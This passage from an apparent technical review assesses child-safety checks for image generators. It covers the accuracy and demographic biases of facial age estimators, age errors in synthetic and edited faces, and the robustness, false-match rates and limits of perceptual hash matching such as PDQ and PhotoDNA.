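Another of their experiments shows that an estimator can do very badly on unfamiliar photographs. They trained the same design on one collection at a time and tested it on the others. A version trained on mugshots had an MAE of 3.2 years on other mugshots but 11.3 years on AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photographs. A version trained on CACD2000, a celebrity collection whose age labels are unreliable, had an MAE of 4.2 years on the same kind of image but 23.1 years on FG-NET, which shows ordinary people at different stages of their lives. Training on several collections together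 removed most of this problem for the kinds of images in those collections.

The finished model also did fairly well on image collections it was not trained on. On the difficult images among them, its MAE was 4.8 years, compared with 5.7 for MiVOLO, a leading estimator that uses the body as well as the face. Both errors are still much larger than those of the best algorithms on NIST's office portraits.

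### Who is missed more often

In NIST's August 2025 results, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys the same age at the cut-off of 25. One of the most accurate, from the French company Idemia, passed 0.9% of girls and 0.2% of boys. Yoti's newest entry at the time passed 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. A single rate for both sexes can therefore understate how often a product wrongly passes girls.

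Region of birth makes a large difference too. NIST uses it as a stand-in for ethnicity, because it considers skin tone too hard to measure reliably from photographs. For 17-year-old boys, the median miss rate was 0.8% for those born in Eastern Europe, about 3% in each of the three Asian regions, 5% in East Africa and 8% in West Africa. (These medians are calculated from the published rates for each algorithm.)

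The two effects can combine. An algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics had the lowest MAE on mugshots and border pictures. In the office portraits, it missed none of the 17-year-old boys from Eastern Europe but 17% of the girls from East Africa. Not every product follows this pattern. Dermalog's first entry missed more girls from Eastern Europe (31%) than from East Africa (13%). The rates for some groups have margins of error of several percentage points, so small differences between products may be due to chance.

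Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that demographic differences were falling among the newest algorithms. A new algorithm from Innovatrics brought the company's MAE for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and one from the German company Cognitec reduced its errors for East African women. Earlier in the year, an algorithm from the American company ROC reached an MAE of 2.5 years for West African men, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, not the share of 17-year-olds who are not identified as minors.

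Gaul and colleagues found similar differences. Their final model detected nearly all the minors with white faces, compared with 94% of those with Asian or Black faces. When it flagged someone as a minor, it was correct 61% of the time for white faces, 26% for Asian faces and 24% for Black faces.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to ethnicity. Many of the white children in the test were aged six to nine and came from one collection of good photographs, while many of the Asian faces belonged to young adults in small, tightly cropped pictures. Many of the Black faces were in mugshots of adults or low-quality webcam images. The researchers also used software to assign the ethnic labels. A fair comparison would need people of the same ages, photographed under the same conditions.

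Similar imbalances affect the results for pose. The model did unusually well on heads turned far to the side, but most of those pictures showed young children, who are easier to recognise as minors. When the researchers compared pictures within age groups, which is a more convincing test, the angle of the head made little difference.

NIST has not established why age estimators are less accurate for some groups. Hanaoka and colleagues list many potential sources of error, including lighting, glasses, cosmetics, sun-damaged skin and facial features that vary with sex and ancestry. Cosmetics might explain part of the difference between girls and boys, but NIST's data don't show who was wearing them.

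Changes between versions suggest that developers can correct some of the differences in accuracy between groups. The first entry from Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, missed 84% of 17-year-old boys from West Africa and 76% of those from East Africa. Its second entry missed 10% and 12%, respectively. The faces were the same in both tests, so the improvement must have come from the software. However, the rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%, so the overall score can improve even when the error rate for one group does not.

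A shortage of labelled photographs of children probably contributes to errors across all groups. In the Spanish researchers' training data, people under 15 were rare and came mostly from three of the six collections. A network trained mainly on adults tends to overestimate the age of minors, which helps explain why a cut-off of 18 missed so many of them in the researchers' test.

Showing the network the available photographs of children more often only partly helps. In one comparison, this left precision at 58%, perhaps because repetition adds no new faces. The researchers propose collecting more photographs of underrepresented groups and using generated images to fill the gaps. But Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* warns that generated faces may not show age the same way as real ones, even if they look convincing.

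### When a model recognises the person

Vision-language models can estimate age without special training. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* and found that a model may match the face to a famous person and give an age based on facts from its training data, rather than on how old the face looks. They call this the identity shortcut. For example, Google's Gemma 3 estimated Will Smith's age as 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32. The estimate was close to his age when the model's training data ended.

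To measure the effect, the researchers compared each model's age estimates with those of MiVOLO, which had probably seen few celebrities in training. For each model, they took the average disagreement on celebrities it could name and subtracted the average disagreement on a random sample from the same collection. The difference was 1.45 years for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 1.16 for Gemma 3. It was less than half a year for three other models and about zero for the sixth, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

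The researchers suggest that Qwen 3.5 uses the shortcut for nearly every picture in the collection, which would leave no difference to measure. This is plausible, because the model's errors fell considerably when the researchers later suppressed the shortcut. If their explanation is right, the first measurement can miss the effect in the models that have it most strongly.

People who aren't famous can also be affected. The researchers collected about 200 images from videos published after the models' training had ended. For 18% of the images, Qwen 3.5's internal activity resembled its activity for celebrities it could name. The figure for the newer Gemma 4 was 11%. The models had no information about these people, so they had probably mistaken them for someone else.

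On FG-NET, the five models with published results had MAEs of 5.2 to 9.0 years, while the Spanish researchers' specialised model had an MAE of 3.6 years. The comparison is approximate because Imgrund and colleagues used a selected sample, and most of their models were small enough to run on a single computer. They also cite work by Ren and colleagues in which vision-language models outperformed specialised estimators. The evidence is mixed, and a strong result on celebrity photographs is not enough reason for a developer to choose a tool.

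Telling the models to ignore the person's identity made no difference. Altering their internal activity to resemble the pattern for unfamiliar faces reduced the MAE by 10.8% on average, and Gemma 3's fell from 8.4 years to 6.2 on FG-NET. Gemma 4, the most accurate of the five, gained almost nothing on FG-NET and became slightly worse on AgeDB. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which providers of closed models don't usually give.

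Recognising celebrities and recalling their ages can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Blur and other ordinary image damage changed most models' estimates less for celebrities they could name than for other people, because the memorised age stayed the same. Many standard test collections consist mainly of celebrities. Developers who want to use a vision-language model to detect minors should test it on people it can't recognise and measure the errors for minors separately, since the published averages combine children and adults.

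## Experiments on synthetic, drawn and edited faces

The people in NIST's photographs have known birth dates, so a wrong estimate is clearly an error by the age estimator. With generated faces, researchers often treat the requested age as correct, so they can't be sure whether a mismatch comes from the image generator or the age estimator.

### Requested and estimated age

For *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) gave three image generators the same 12,960 prompts for selfie-style portraits of men and women of 212 nationalities, at 30 ages from 10 to 78. They then estimated the age of every face with MiVOLO and with JAM, their own company's estimator. The table shows the average gap in years between requested and estimated age.

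| Generator | Gap using MiVOLO | Gap using JAM |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Realism | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| FLUX.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Gaps of three to five years look respectable beside NIST's results for photographs. The correlation between requested and estimated age was also high, at 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But over a range of almost 70 years of age, a generator can score well just by making old people look old and young people look young. The correlation was much weaker within a single decade. When JAM estimated the ages of FLUX.1's faces, it was 0.38 for people in their twenties and 0.20 for those in their thirties. Asking FLUX.1 for a 22-year-old instead of a 28-year-old therefore made little difference to the estimate.

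For requested ages of 10 to 19, JAM's estimates differed from the requested age by an average of 1.9 years for Stable Diffusion 3.5, that generator's best age group, and 4.8 years for FLUX.1. The correlation for FLUX.1 was 0.83, higher than in most other age groups, probably because faces change so much between 10 and 19. These averages include 18- and 19-year-olds and ignore the direction of the error, so they don't show how often a face requested as a minor received an adult estimate. JAM's estimates for this group also deserve extra caution because the real images used in the research came only from people over 18, according to the privacy note in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*

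JAM estimated that 2% to 3% of the faces from FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were more than 11 years younger than requested, and that 3% to 5% were more than 11 years older. The younger faces matter more for child safety because they can include people requested as adults who look like minors. Most of these mismatches probably didn't move a face from one side of 18 to the other, since they often involved older people or stylised pictures.

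### Is the generator wrong, or the estimator?

Comparing the estimated age with the age in the prompt doesn't separate the generator's error from the estimator's. Suppose a prompt asks for a 16-year-old and the estimator returns 23. If most people would say the face looks 20, the generator was off by four years and the estimator by three. The errors can also cancel out. If the face looks 20 and the estimator returns 16, the estimate matches the prompt even though both programs were off by four years.

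Novikov and colleagues treated the age in the prompt as the true age, but comparing their two estimators gives some indication of whether the generator or the estimator was wrong. Both estimators had their largest average gap on FLUX.1, which suggests that it was the worst of the three generators at following a requested age. However, MiVOLO's estimates were more than 11 years from the requested age for over 8% of FLUX.1's faces, a larger share than JAM's. Both were tested on the same pictures, so at least one must have been wrong about some of them. The researchers also write that JAM was more erratic on synthetic faces than on real ones from the company's everyday work, but they don't give matching figures for the real faces.

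Agreement between estimators is only partial evidence that their estimates are correct, because they can make the same mistakes, as they did on Noah Kalina's self-portraits. For example, two estimators with the same weakness on generated skin will agree and both be wrong.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, had the same problem in an audit of eight generators. To check FairFace, the free classifier they used to assign faces to age bands, they requested faces from five age groups. FairFace often confused neighbouring groups. After looking at the images, the researchers attributed the errors to the generators, because teenagers and adults aged 20 to 39 were often impossible to tell apart.

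This is plausible but not proven. FairFace also makes mistakes on real photographs, and put only 73% of faces in the right age band on average across three collections. The team could have settled the question by asking people who hadn't seen the prompts to judge the ages. It recruited 19 such people, but only to check its race labels. If the researchers are right, a better estimator would not solve the problem, because the pictures would lack the visual differences between a teenager and a young adult.

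In *When Synthetic Faces Fail*, Götzinger and Frick (2026) fine-tuned 199 versions of an image generator, each for one age and one gender, and produced 29,850 faces. They then trained new age estimators on these faces, using the intended ages as labels, and tested the estimators on seven datasets. Their average error was 21 to 27 years at every age, including ages for which the generators had plenty of training photographs.

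Next, the researchers kept the pictures but replaced the intended ages with estimates from an outside age estimator. Estimators trained with the new labels made errors about half as large. Replacing the labels should not have helped this much if the generators had drawn the right ages, so most of the mislabelling came from generators drawing faces of the wrong age. The remaining error, still more than ten years, could come from the outside estimator's mistakes or from other differences between generated and real faces.

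The 21-to-27-year error is not directly comparable with the much smaller gaps in the previous table. Novikov and colleagues compared the age requested for each picture with an estimate from that picture, whereas Götzinger and Frick measured the error of an estimator trained on mislabelled pictures. Their result also applies to only one fine-tuning method, so it doesn't show that popular generators miss the requested age by decades.

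The most direct way to separate the two sources of error is to ask a panel who have not seen the prompts how old each face looks. The generator's error is the gap between the age in the prompt and the panel's average, and the estimator's error is the gap between that average and the software's estimate. Panels can be very consistent. In *Testing for individual differences in the effects of men’s physical attractiveness*, a psychology study, 20 women judged the ages of 200 AI-generated male faces. The reliability of their combined ratings was 0.98 out of 1, so another panel of similar people would probably have ranked the faces in almost the same order.

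A consistent panel can still be biased. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age*, write that people typically overestimate the age of smiling faces compared with neutral ones. But *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research* reports that happy expressions made AI-generated faces look younger. A tester should therefore avoid comparing smiling faces from one generator with serious faces from another. These biases are a bigger problem for measuring true age than apparent age, because a rule based on how old someone looks is close to a rule about ordinary viewers' judgment.

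### 3D characters and drawings

In one small 2026 comparison, age estimators had more trouble with computer-rendered characters than with photorealistic generated faces. In *Perceiving Age Beyond Reality*, Xavier, Araujo and colleagues tested four age-estimation apps from Google's app store on photographs, 3D characters and faces generated by DALL-E 3. Every face belonged to one of two age groups, 20 to 30 or 60 to 70. The researchers measured each error from the middle of the group, so an app that correctly estimated a face's age as 20 would still score an error of five years.

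| Type of face | Average error of the four apps (years) |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the FairFace collection | 4.8 |
| AI-generated faces | 6.0 |
| Photographs of celebrities | 7.9 |
| 3D characters with varied skin tones | 9.1 |
| 3D characters, original versions | 9.2 |

The AI-generated faces were easier than the celebrity photographs but harder than the FairFace ones. Xavier and colleagues suggest that generated pictures lack the motion blur and complicated lighting of real photographs. Another possible explanation is that generators draw typical 25- or 65-year-olds, with fewer people who look unusually old or young for their age. If so, the advantage would shrink near 18, where the age of even a typical face is hard to judge.

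The team also tested CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a written description fits an image. CLIP classified each image as "young" or "old" and was right for 83% of the photographs, 96% of the AI-generated faces and 24% of the 3D characters. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the 24% score suggests that CLIP systematically misclassified the characters' age, or that something was wrong with the test.

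The 112 human participants chose an age band for each face, but they saw only the artificial faces, so their results can't be compared with human performance on photographs. About 64% of their answers for the young AI-generated faces were "20–29", compared with 40% for the original 3D characters and 32% for the versions with varied skin tones. For the older faces of each type, only about a third of the answers were in the right band.

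These numbers come from very few different faces. The 54 AI-generated pictures show three kinds of person at two ages, each in nine skin tones, and the 110 character pictures show five characters at two ages. An app that misjudges one character will probably misjudge most of its variants. The researchers ran no significance tests and included no minors. The gap between 3D characters and photographs is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the smaller differences could easily change with other faces.

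No published research seems to measure age errors for drawings. One reason is that many tools never produce an estimate for them. According to *Age Estimation & Minor Detection*, the documentation for Sightengine's commercial service, the software returns no age for drawings, paintings, animations, 3D renders, statues, dolls or "obvious AI-generated faces", and lists them separately as artificial faces.

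This is a reasonable choice, since an age estimate for a cartoon from a model designed for photographs might be meaningless. But a safeguard must not treat the missing estimate as a pass. It is better to send pictures on the separate list to another check, such as a vision-language model or a human reviewer. The word "obvious" is also a problem for image generators, because the service may estimate an age for one generated face but not for a slightly less realistic one from the same generator.

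Face detectors can remove drawings before age estimation begins. In Wei and colleagues' audit, cartoon-style pictures failed face detection, and the researchers replaced every picture without a detectable face. Across all conditions, between 0.4% and 6.7% of each generator's pictures failed, mostly because something covered the face. Replacing them makes sense in a study of who appears in generated portraits, but in a working safeguard those pictures most need another check, and an error rate calculated without them looks better than it should.

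Even with a suitable tool, a tester would have to decide what counts as an error. A cartoon character may be 25 in the script but drawn with a child's large eyes and small chin. Human estimates of apparent age, in years, are the only practical standard.

### Edited photographs

One advantage of edited photographs over generated faces is that a tester can estimate the person's age before and after the edit. The person's true age stays the same, so any change in the estimate must come from the edit.

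Chaves, Agarwal and colleagues studied covered faces this way in *A Data Augmentation Strategy for Improving Age Estimation to Support CSEM Detection*. (CSEM, child sexual exploitation material, is another term for CSAM.) They work on tools for police, who often find that offenders have hidden part of a victim's face. The researchers covered either the eyes or the mouth in test photographs and compared the errors with those on the uncovered originals. The ranges below depend on which part they covered.

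| True age | Average error, uncovered (years) | Average error, partly covered (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 13.0 | 18.9–28.2 |
| 11–20 | 4.4 | 8.5–12.6 |
| All ages, 1–81 | 3.3 | 5.3–6.5 |

The error for people aged 11 to 20 roughly doubled or more, although the training data had included covered faces. The average for all ages hides this because most of the photographs showed adults. These results probably exaggerate the problem for current products, because the team chose a very small model that could run on any device and shrank every face to 64 by 64 pixels. Even with uncovered faces, its error for children under 11 was 13 years, which would make it useless as a child detector. On another collection of photographs, the model was already so inaccurate on uncovered faces, with an error of 12.7 years, that covering them only raised the error to between 13.1 and 13.6 years.

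The practical lesson is still sound: a safeguard should treat an estimate from a partly covered face as unreliable.

Chaves and colleagues also added synthetic faces of minors and older people to the training data. This cut the error in estimated age from 16.3 to 13.0 years for children aged 1 to 10, but raised it from 4.2 to 4.4 years for people aged 11 to 20. Synthetic training faces may therefore help least near the legal age limit and most with young children, whom estimators rarely mistake for adults when trained on enough examples.

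The evidence on make-up is weaker. Anda, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation*, ran two cloud services on more than 21,800 photographs of minors and looked for features associated with larger errors. They found only weak relationships for Amazon's service. For Microsoft's, lip make-up correlated mildly with error (0.33) at age two but not notably near 18, and only among photographs where the service was more than five years off.

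Even that result is doubtful, because Microsoft's own software identified who was wearing make-up and was often wrong. It also reported moustaches on one-year-olds, typically because they had food around their mouths. The age labels are also a problem, because Microsoft's service had helped to validate the dataset before human volunteers checked it. This may partly explain why Microsoft's average error was 2.1 years and Amazon's was 4.1.

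Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, instead gave an estimator correct information about each person's make-up, expression, gender and ethnicity. The average error fell only from 7.9 to 7.8 years for true age and from 6.2 to 6.0 years for apparent age. Either make-up matters little on average or the estimator could already detect it in the picture. The estimator may also have been too inaccurate to benefit, so it is unclear whether this information would help modern estimators.

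Retouching has a clearer effect, at least on human viewers. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024) found that a beauty filter lowered the perceived age of faces by 5.9 years on average, 11.0 years for middle-aged people and 2.3 years for young ones. The study didn't test age estimators. If the filter lowered their estimates as much, a safeguard with a cut-off of 25 would flag more young adults. In the bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, it would flag about 94% of 22-year-olds instead of 80%.

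AI editors can change more than the user asked for. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three editors 84 portraits of adults and 20 instructions, producing 5,040 edited pictures. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but two vision-language models rated 62% to 71% of the results as having lighter skin, depending on the editor. Human raters saw the same pattern across groups, though their average scores were closer to "no change".

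The study shows that an editor may alter features that users expect it to preserve. It also scored changes in age, but it doesn't show how far editors shift apparent age by accident, because its five-point scale can't be converted into years and the averages include edits meant to make people look older. Nobody seems to have measured how often editors accidentally change a teenager's apparent age.

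Research on age-editing software is often circular. To train the editor in *TimeMachine*, Mi, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected about a million faces and labelled their ages with MiVOLO. They then used MiVOLO to score the editor's results. An editor trained this way can learn MiVOLO's mistakes. If MiVOLO wrongly estimates that a certain kind of 20-year-old face is 16, the editor may produce that face when asked for a 16-year-old, and MiVOLO will score it as correct.

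Mi and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their results with four other estimators, which supported the same conclusions. *AgeBooth* (2025) describes an editor tested at target ages of 15, 45 and 75, with MiVOLO as the only estimator. Small errors in such papers show that the estimated age is close to the editor's target age, but they don't prove that the estimator would recognise an edited 15-year-old.

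### Generators that make some children look older

Some image generators depict Black girls as older than White girls when the prompts ask for the same age. Castleman and Korolova (2025) tested for this in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* because research on people has found that adults tend to see Black girls as older and more mature than their White peers, a pattern psychologists call adultification.

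The researchers asked four generators for pictures of Black and White girls aged 10, 14 and 18. They got 360 pictures from each generator, 60 for every combination of race and age. They recruited 192 people in the United States, balanced by race and gender, and collected six judgments of every picture. The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked than the White girls on average. A minus sign means they looked younger, and an asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05).

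| Requested age | Meta | Playground | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.2* | −0.4 |
| 14 | 1.2* | 0.8 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| 18 | 2.2* | 3.5* | 2.5* | −0.5 |

The bias is clearest at 18, where three of the four generators made Black girls look two to three and a half years older. For girls under 18, only Meta's generator made Black girls look older by a statistically reliable margin, while Stable Diffusion made them look younger by a statistically reliable margin at age 10. Because the pattern varies between generators, developers have to test their own.

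Using human judges avoids the uncertainty about age estimators, but the judges may have the bias that the study was looking for. If so, they should have added years to the Black girls from every generator. Instead, at age 14, Black girls were judged anywhere from 1.2 years older to 2.7 years younger than White girls, depending on the generator, so the generators themselves must differ. These gaps compare the two groups with each other and not with the requested age, so a two-year gap could mean that a generator made Black girls look too old, White girls too young, or some of each.

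Novikov and colleagues also found differences by gender and region. By JAM's estimates, FLUX.1 made men look 2.2 years older than requested and women 0.7 years older. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made women look 1.1 years younger and men 0.3 years younger. Epic Realism made African faces look 2.0 years younger than requested and Asian faces 2.6 years younger. JAM is itself biased, so some of these differences may come from the estimator.

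A generator's bias can add to an estimator's. With a cut-off of 25, the bell-curve estimator passes 1.1% of faces that look 17. If a generator makes a group look two years older than requested, faces requested as 17 will look 19, and 4.3% will pass. The same share will pass if only the estimator is biased and overestimates the group's age by two years. With both biases, about 13% will pass. This combination is realistic, since miss rates in NIST's test also varied widely by region of birth.

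The estimator is correct in some of these passes. If a person requested as 17 looks 19 to most viewers, an output check that judges appearance is right to treat the face as an adult's, and only a prompt check can catch the request for a minor. The reverse error, a woman requested as 19 who looks 17, is more dangerous because only the output check can catch it.

Human bias could also hide the problem from testers. If a panel sees Black girls as older than they are, and a developer treats the panel's judgments as the correct answers, an estimator with the same bias will appear accurate. Testing the panel on photographs of real children with known ages would measure that bias.

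### Few tests include synthetic minors

Very few published studies test age estimators on synthetic faces of people under 18. Novikov and colleagues included requested ages from 10 upwards but combined 10-to-17-year-olds with young adults. Wei and colleagues requested faces of children and teenagers only to check their classifier. Castleman and Korolova measured apparent age at 10 and 14 but didn't report results for any age estimator. Developers most need to know what share of synthetic faces look under 18 to people but are classified as adult by an estimator, and none of these studies reports it.

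Synthetic images of children's faces already exist. Falkenberg, Bensen Ottsen and colleagues (2024), in *Child face recognition at scale*, created 188,328 synthetic face images of 1,652 invented people at various ages, including childhood. They used them to test whether software can recognise the same child in different pictures, not whether it can tell the child's age. *Synthetic Speaking Children* (2023) describes another collection, whose creators checked the faces with tools for face detection, identity and gender but don't mention checking age.

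Synthetic faces are useful for testing because they don't require photographs of real children. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, questions whether it is acceptable to test a service that affects real children's lives on children who don't exist. That objection is strong for an age check when people sign up for a social network, since every user is real, but much weaker for an image generator's output check, which has to work on invented people. The roadmap also warns that data protection law may cover some synthetic faces, depending on how developers made them.

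A useful test could be fairly small. If an estimator misses about 8% of synthetic faces that look 17, roughly the median in NIST's test of real 17-year-olds, a tester needs about 700 such faces to measure the rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. Novikov and colleagues already requested 432 portraits per age from each of three generators. Six human judgments per face would total 4,200 judgments, about half as many as Castleman and Korolova collected.

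## Hash matching and images never seen before

Hash matching checks whether a new file is a copy of an image that a person has already reviewed, so it doesn't need to estimate age.

### Two kinds of fingerprint

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the exact contents of a file. Identical files always get the same code, and even the smallest change produces a completely different one. Farid illustrates this in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* with MD5, an old cryptographic hash that is still common. The MD5 code for the article's title begins 7b2cc72c, but if the first letter is lower case, it begins 6df033f2.

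Two different files almost never have the same MD5 hash, but MD5 matching finds only exact copies. If a website recompresses a picture, the hash changes even if nobody can see the difference.

A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains a simple version. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a grid. Each square gets a 1 if it is brighter than the average square and a 0 otherwise, and the digits in order form the hash. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. It reports a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen cut-off.

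Here is an invented example with a grid of four by four squares:

| Picture | Hash | Distance from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known image | 1100 1100 0110 0011 | |
| Exact copy | 1100 1100 0110 0011 | 0 |
| Recompressed copy | 1100 1110 0110 0011 | 1 |
| Different picture with a similar layout | 1000 1101 0111 0011 | 3 |
| Tiny, blurred copy | 1101 1110 0100 0111 | 4 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 0101 1100 1010 | 8 |

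No cut-off classifies all five pictures correctly. With a cut-off of 0, the software finds only the exact copy. At 1, it also finds the recompressed copy. At 3, it wrongly matches a different picture and still misses the blurred copy. At 4, it finds every copy but keeps the false match. The unrelated picture differs at half the positions, which is the average expected by chance.

Real hashes are much longer, so they separate copies from other pictures better. Meta's PDQ hash has 256 bits, and the usual cut-off for a match is about 30 differing bits. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that recompressed copies differed from their originals in about 1% of PDQ's bits on average, or two to three bits. In the same test, the closest pair of unrelated pictures differed in 64 bits, a quarter of the total. However, at least one recompressed copy differed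 from its original in 45% of the bits, almost as many as an unrelated picture typically would. This can happen when a picture has very little detail, and PDQ calculates a quality score to identify such pictures.

Microsoft has not published the full method behind PhotoDNA, but Steinebach (2024) reconstructs it from public information in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and measures how sharply the brightness changes in four directions within each square, which gives 144 numbers. The distance between two pictures combines the differences between all 144, so PhotoDNA's cut-offs are on a different scale from PDQ's.

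### How reliably copies match

One of the few tests on real abuse images comes from the Australian police, who may lawfully hold them. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (*PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, 2019) altered 225,887 images from ten investigations and compared the PDQ hash of each altered version with that of its original. When they converted the images to a randomly chosen file format, 99.96% still matched at a cut-off of 30, and about 95% kept the same hash. Nearly all moderately shrunken copies also matched, but PDQ missed many very small thumbnails.

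PDQ did much worse when an edit covered or removed part of the image. A service can store extra hashes for altered versions of each image, but Dalins and colleagues warn that this slows the search and makes false matches more likely.

Steinebach found a similar pattern for PhotoDNA, using 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. About 98.7% of recompressed or resized copies matched their originals at a cut-off of 150, and about 99.6% did at 175. Neither cut-off produced a false match, although the photographs looked alike. The lightest cropping made almost no difference, but the match rate fell steeply with heavier cropping, even though a person would have recognised the picture at once.

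Ordinary changes that people and websites make to images every day can weaken hash matching, and deliberate alteration can weaken it further. A developer should therefore not treat the absence of a match as evidence that an upload is new, let alone harmless.

### How rare false matches are

In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced this figure to a 2019 report by Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. They found no explanation in the report of how he had arrived at the figure.

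They then ran their own test on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, comparing every picture with every other. One pair of clearly different pictures matched at a cut-off of 150, and 32 pairs matched at 175. The researchers express this as 0.001% and 0.03% of the pictures, which is about 500,000 and 15 million times higher than one in 50 billion.

Much of that gap depends on what one counts. The collection contains about 20.5 billion possible pairs, so one false match is a rate of one in 20.5 billion comparisons, which is fairly close to the official figure. At 175, the rate is about one in 640 million comparisons.

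But a service compares each upload with every image on a list, so the risk of a false match grows with the length of the list. With three million images on the list, the celebrity results imply about 150 false matches per million uploads at a cut-off of 150, and about 4,700 at 175. Farid considers even one false match per 10,000 images (100 per million) too many for a platform that receives billions of uploads a day.

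These estimates are rough, and the first is based on a single false match. They also assume that the uploads and the listed images resemble each other as much as celebrity portraits do. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested an equally large collection of pictures without people, they found no false matches. Portraits produce more of them because faces have similar layouts. On the portraits, PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit code produced false matches about as often as an ideal 34-bit code would.

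Steinebach's larger test is consistent with these results. It compared 600 pictures with a collection of 160,000, and those comparisons, about 96 million in all, were too few to make a false match likely at either rate. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest pair, well beyond both cut-offs, was two photographs apparently taken moments apart.

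Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of similar pictures at a cut-off of 150 and 17.8% at 175, while Steinebach reports about 1%. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's similar pictures included separate photographs of someone in almost the same pose, which are not copies, so their figures are weak evidence of how often PhotoDNA misses a true copy. The figures do show that PhotoDNA often fails to match two nearly identical photographs, which matters if only one is on the list.

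Figures from live services are scarce. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false positive rate of 0.12%, after appeals, that Meta reported for 2024. This is probably the share of flags that proved wrong, not the share of harmless images that Meta flagged. The true rate may be higher, because some people whose pictures were wrongly flagged may never have appealed.

How much human checking a match needs depends partly on the similarity cut-off. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* asks services to consider how confident they are in their matches, including whether they have set the software to find as many copies as possible and whether anyone has verified the hashes.

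### The argument from novelty

The main limit of hash matching is that a newly generated image usually has no close match on the list. Even software that never made a mistake could not flag such an image until someone had found it, verified it and added its hash. Since almost everything an image generator produces is new, hash matching is of little use for checking its output.

ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from an organisation that provides free safety software, states that new material "by definition, won't match any existing hash". This is not always true of an edited copy of a known image. A copy with slightly adjusted colours keeps its layout and will probably match, but if the editing tool redraws most of the picture, the new hash may be as far from the original's as that of an unrelated image.

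Hashing is more useful before the edit than after it, because the uploaded original may be on a hash list. Such uploads are common. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 145,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file without a text prompt, and more than 30,000 of people uploading a file with a prompt to try to generate CSAM.

If the edit took place elsewhere, a service has only the edited image. *EditTrack* (2025) describes a test for whether an AI editor made a suspicious image from a particular original. The method edits the original again and checks for the traces that editing leaves. It requires the original, not just its hash, so only a body that may lawfully hold abuse images could use it on them.

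Once someone has verified a generated image already in circulation and added its hash to the list, the software can find copies of it as easily as copies of a photograph. An image is therefore "new" only until it is listed, and faster verification shortens the time during which it can spread undetected. But the entry covers only that picture. Running the same prompt again produces another picture, which needs its own entry.

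Hash matching cannot be relied on to detect a new image of a known victim, because a perceptual hash identifies a picture, not the person in it. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A hash list may therefore contain hundreds of images of a child and still not help to detect a newly generated image of that child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) often sees new imagery of well-known victims, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

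Hash matching also finds nothing when someone uploads an ordinary family photograph and asks an image-editing tool to sexualise a child in it. The software correctly passes the original photograph, which is harmless and on no list, but it would also pass the abusive result because that image would be new. Detecting the request requires a check on the prompt, while detecting the result requires software that can assess an unfamiliar picture.

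### What the lists contain

The IWF's *All-time hash data* lists 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, of which 3,049,074 were for images and the rest for videos. The charity added 317,101 hashes during the year. Its staff look at every item before adding it, so matches are usually trustworthy, but the list cannot grow as fast as a generator can produce images.

Human verification is hardest for older teenagers. The IWF says it must be certain that someone is under 18 before it asks a website to remove an image, and for 16- and 17-year-olds it often relies on police information about identified victims. Its list is therefore probably less complete for these ages, at which age estimators also miss most minors. Assessors can judge a person invented by a model only by apparent age.

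No child-protection body seems to publish the number of AI-generated images on its hash list. The IWF adds realistic ones to its main list and puts drawings, cartoons and similar pictures on a separate one. In 2025 it identified 4,586 realistic AI-generated images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 AI-generated images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Even if each had its own entry, they would make up less than 0.5% of the main list.

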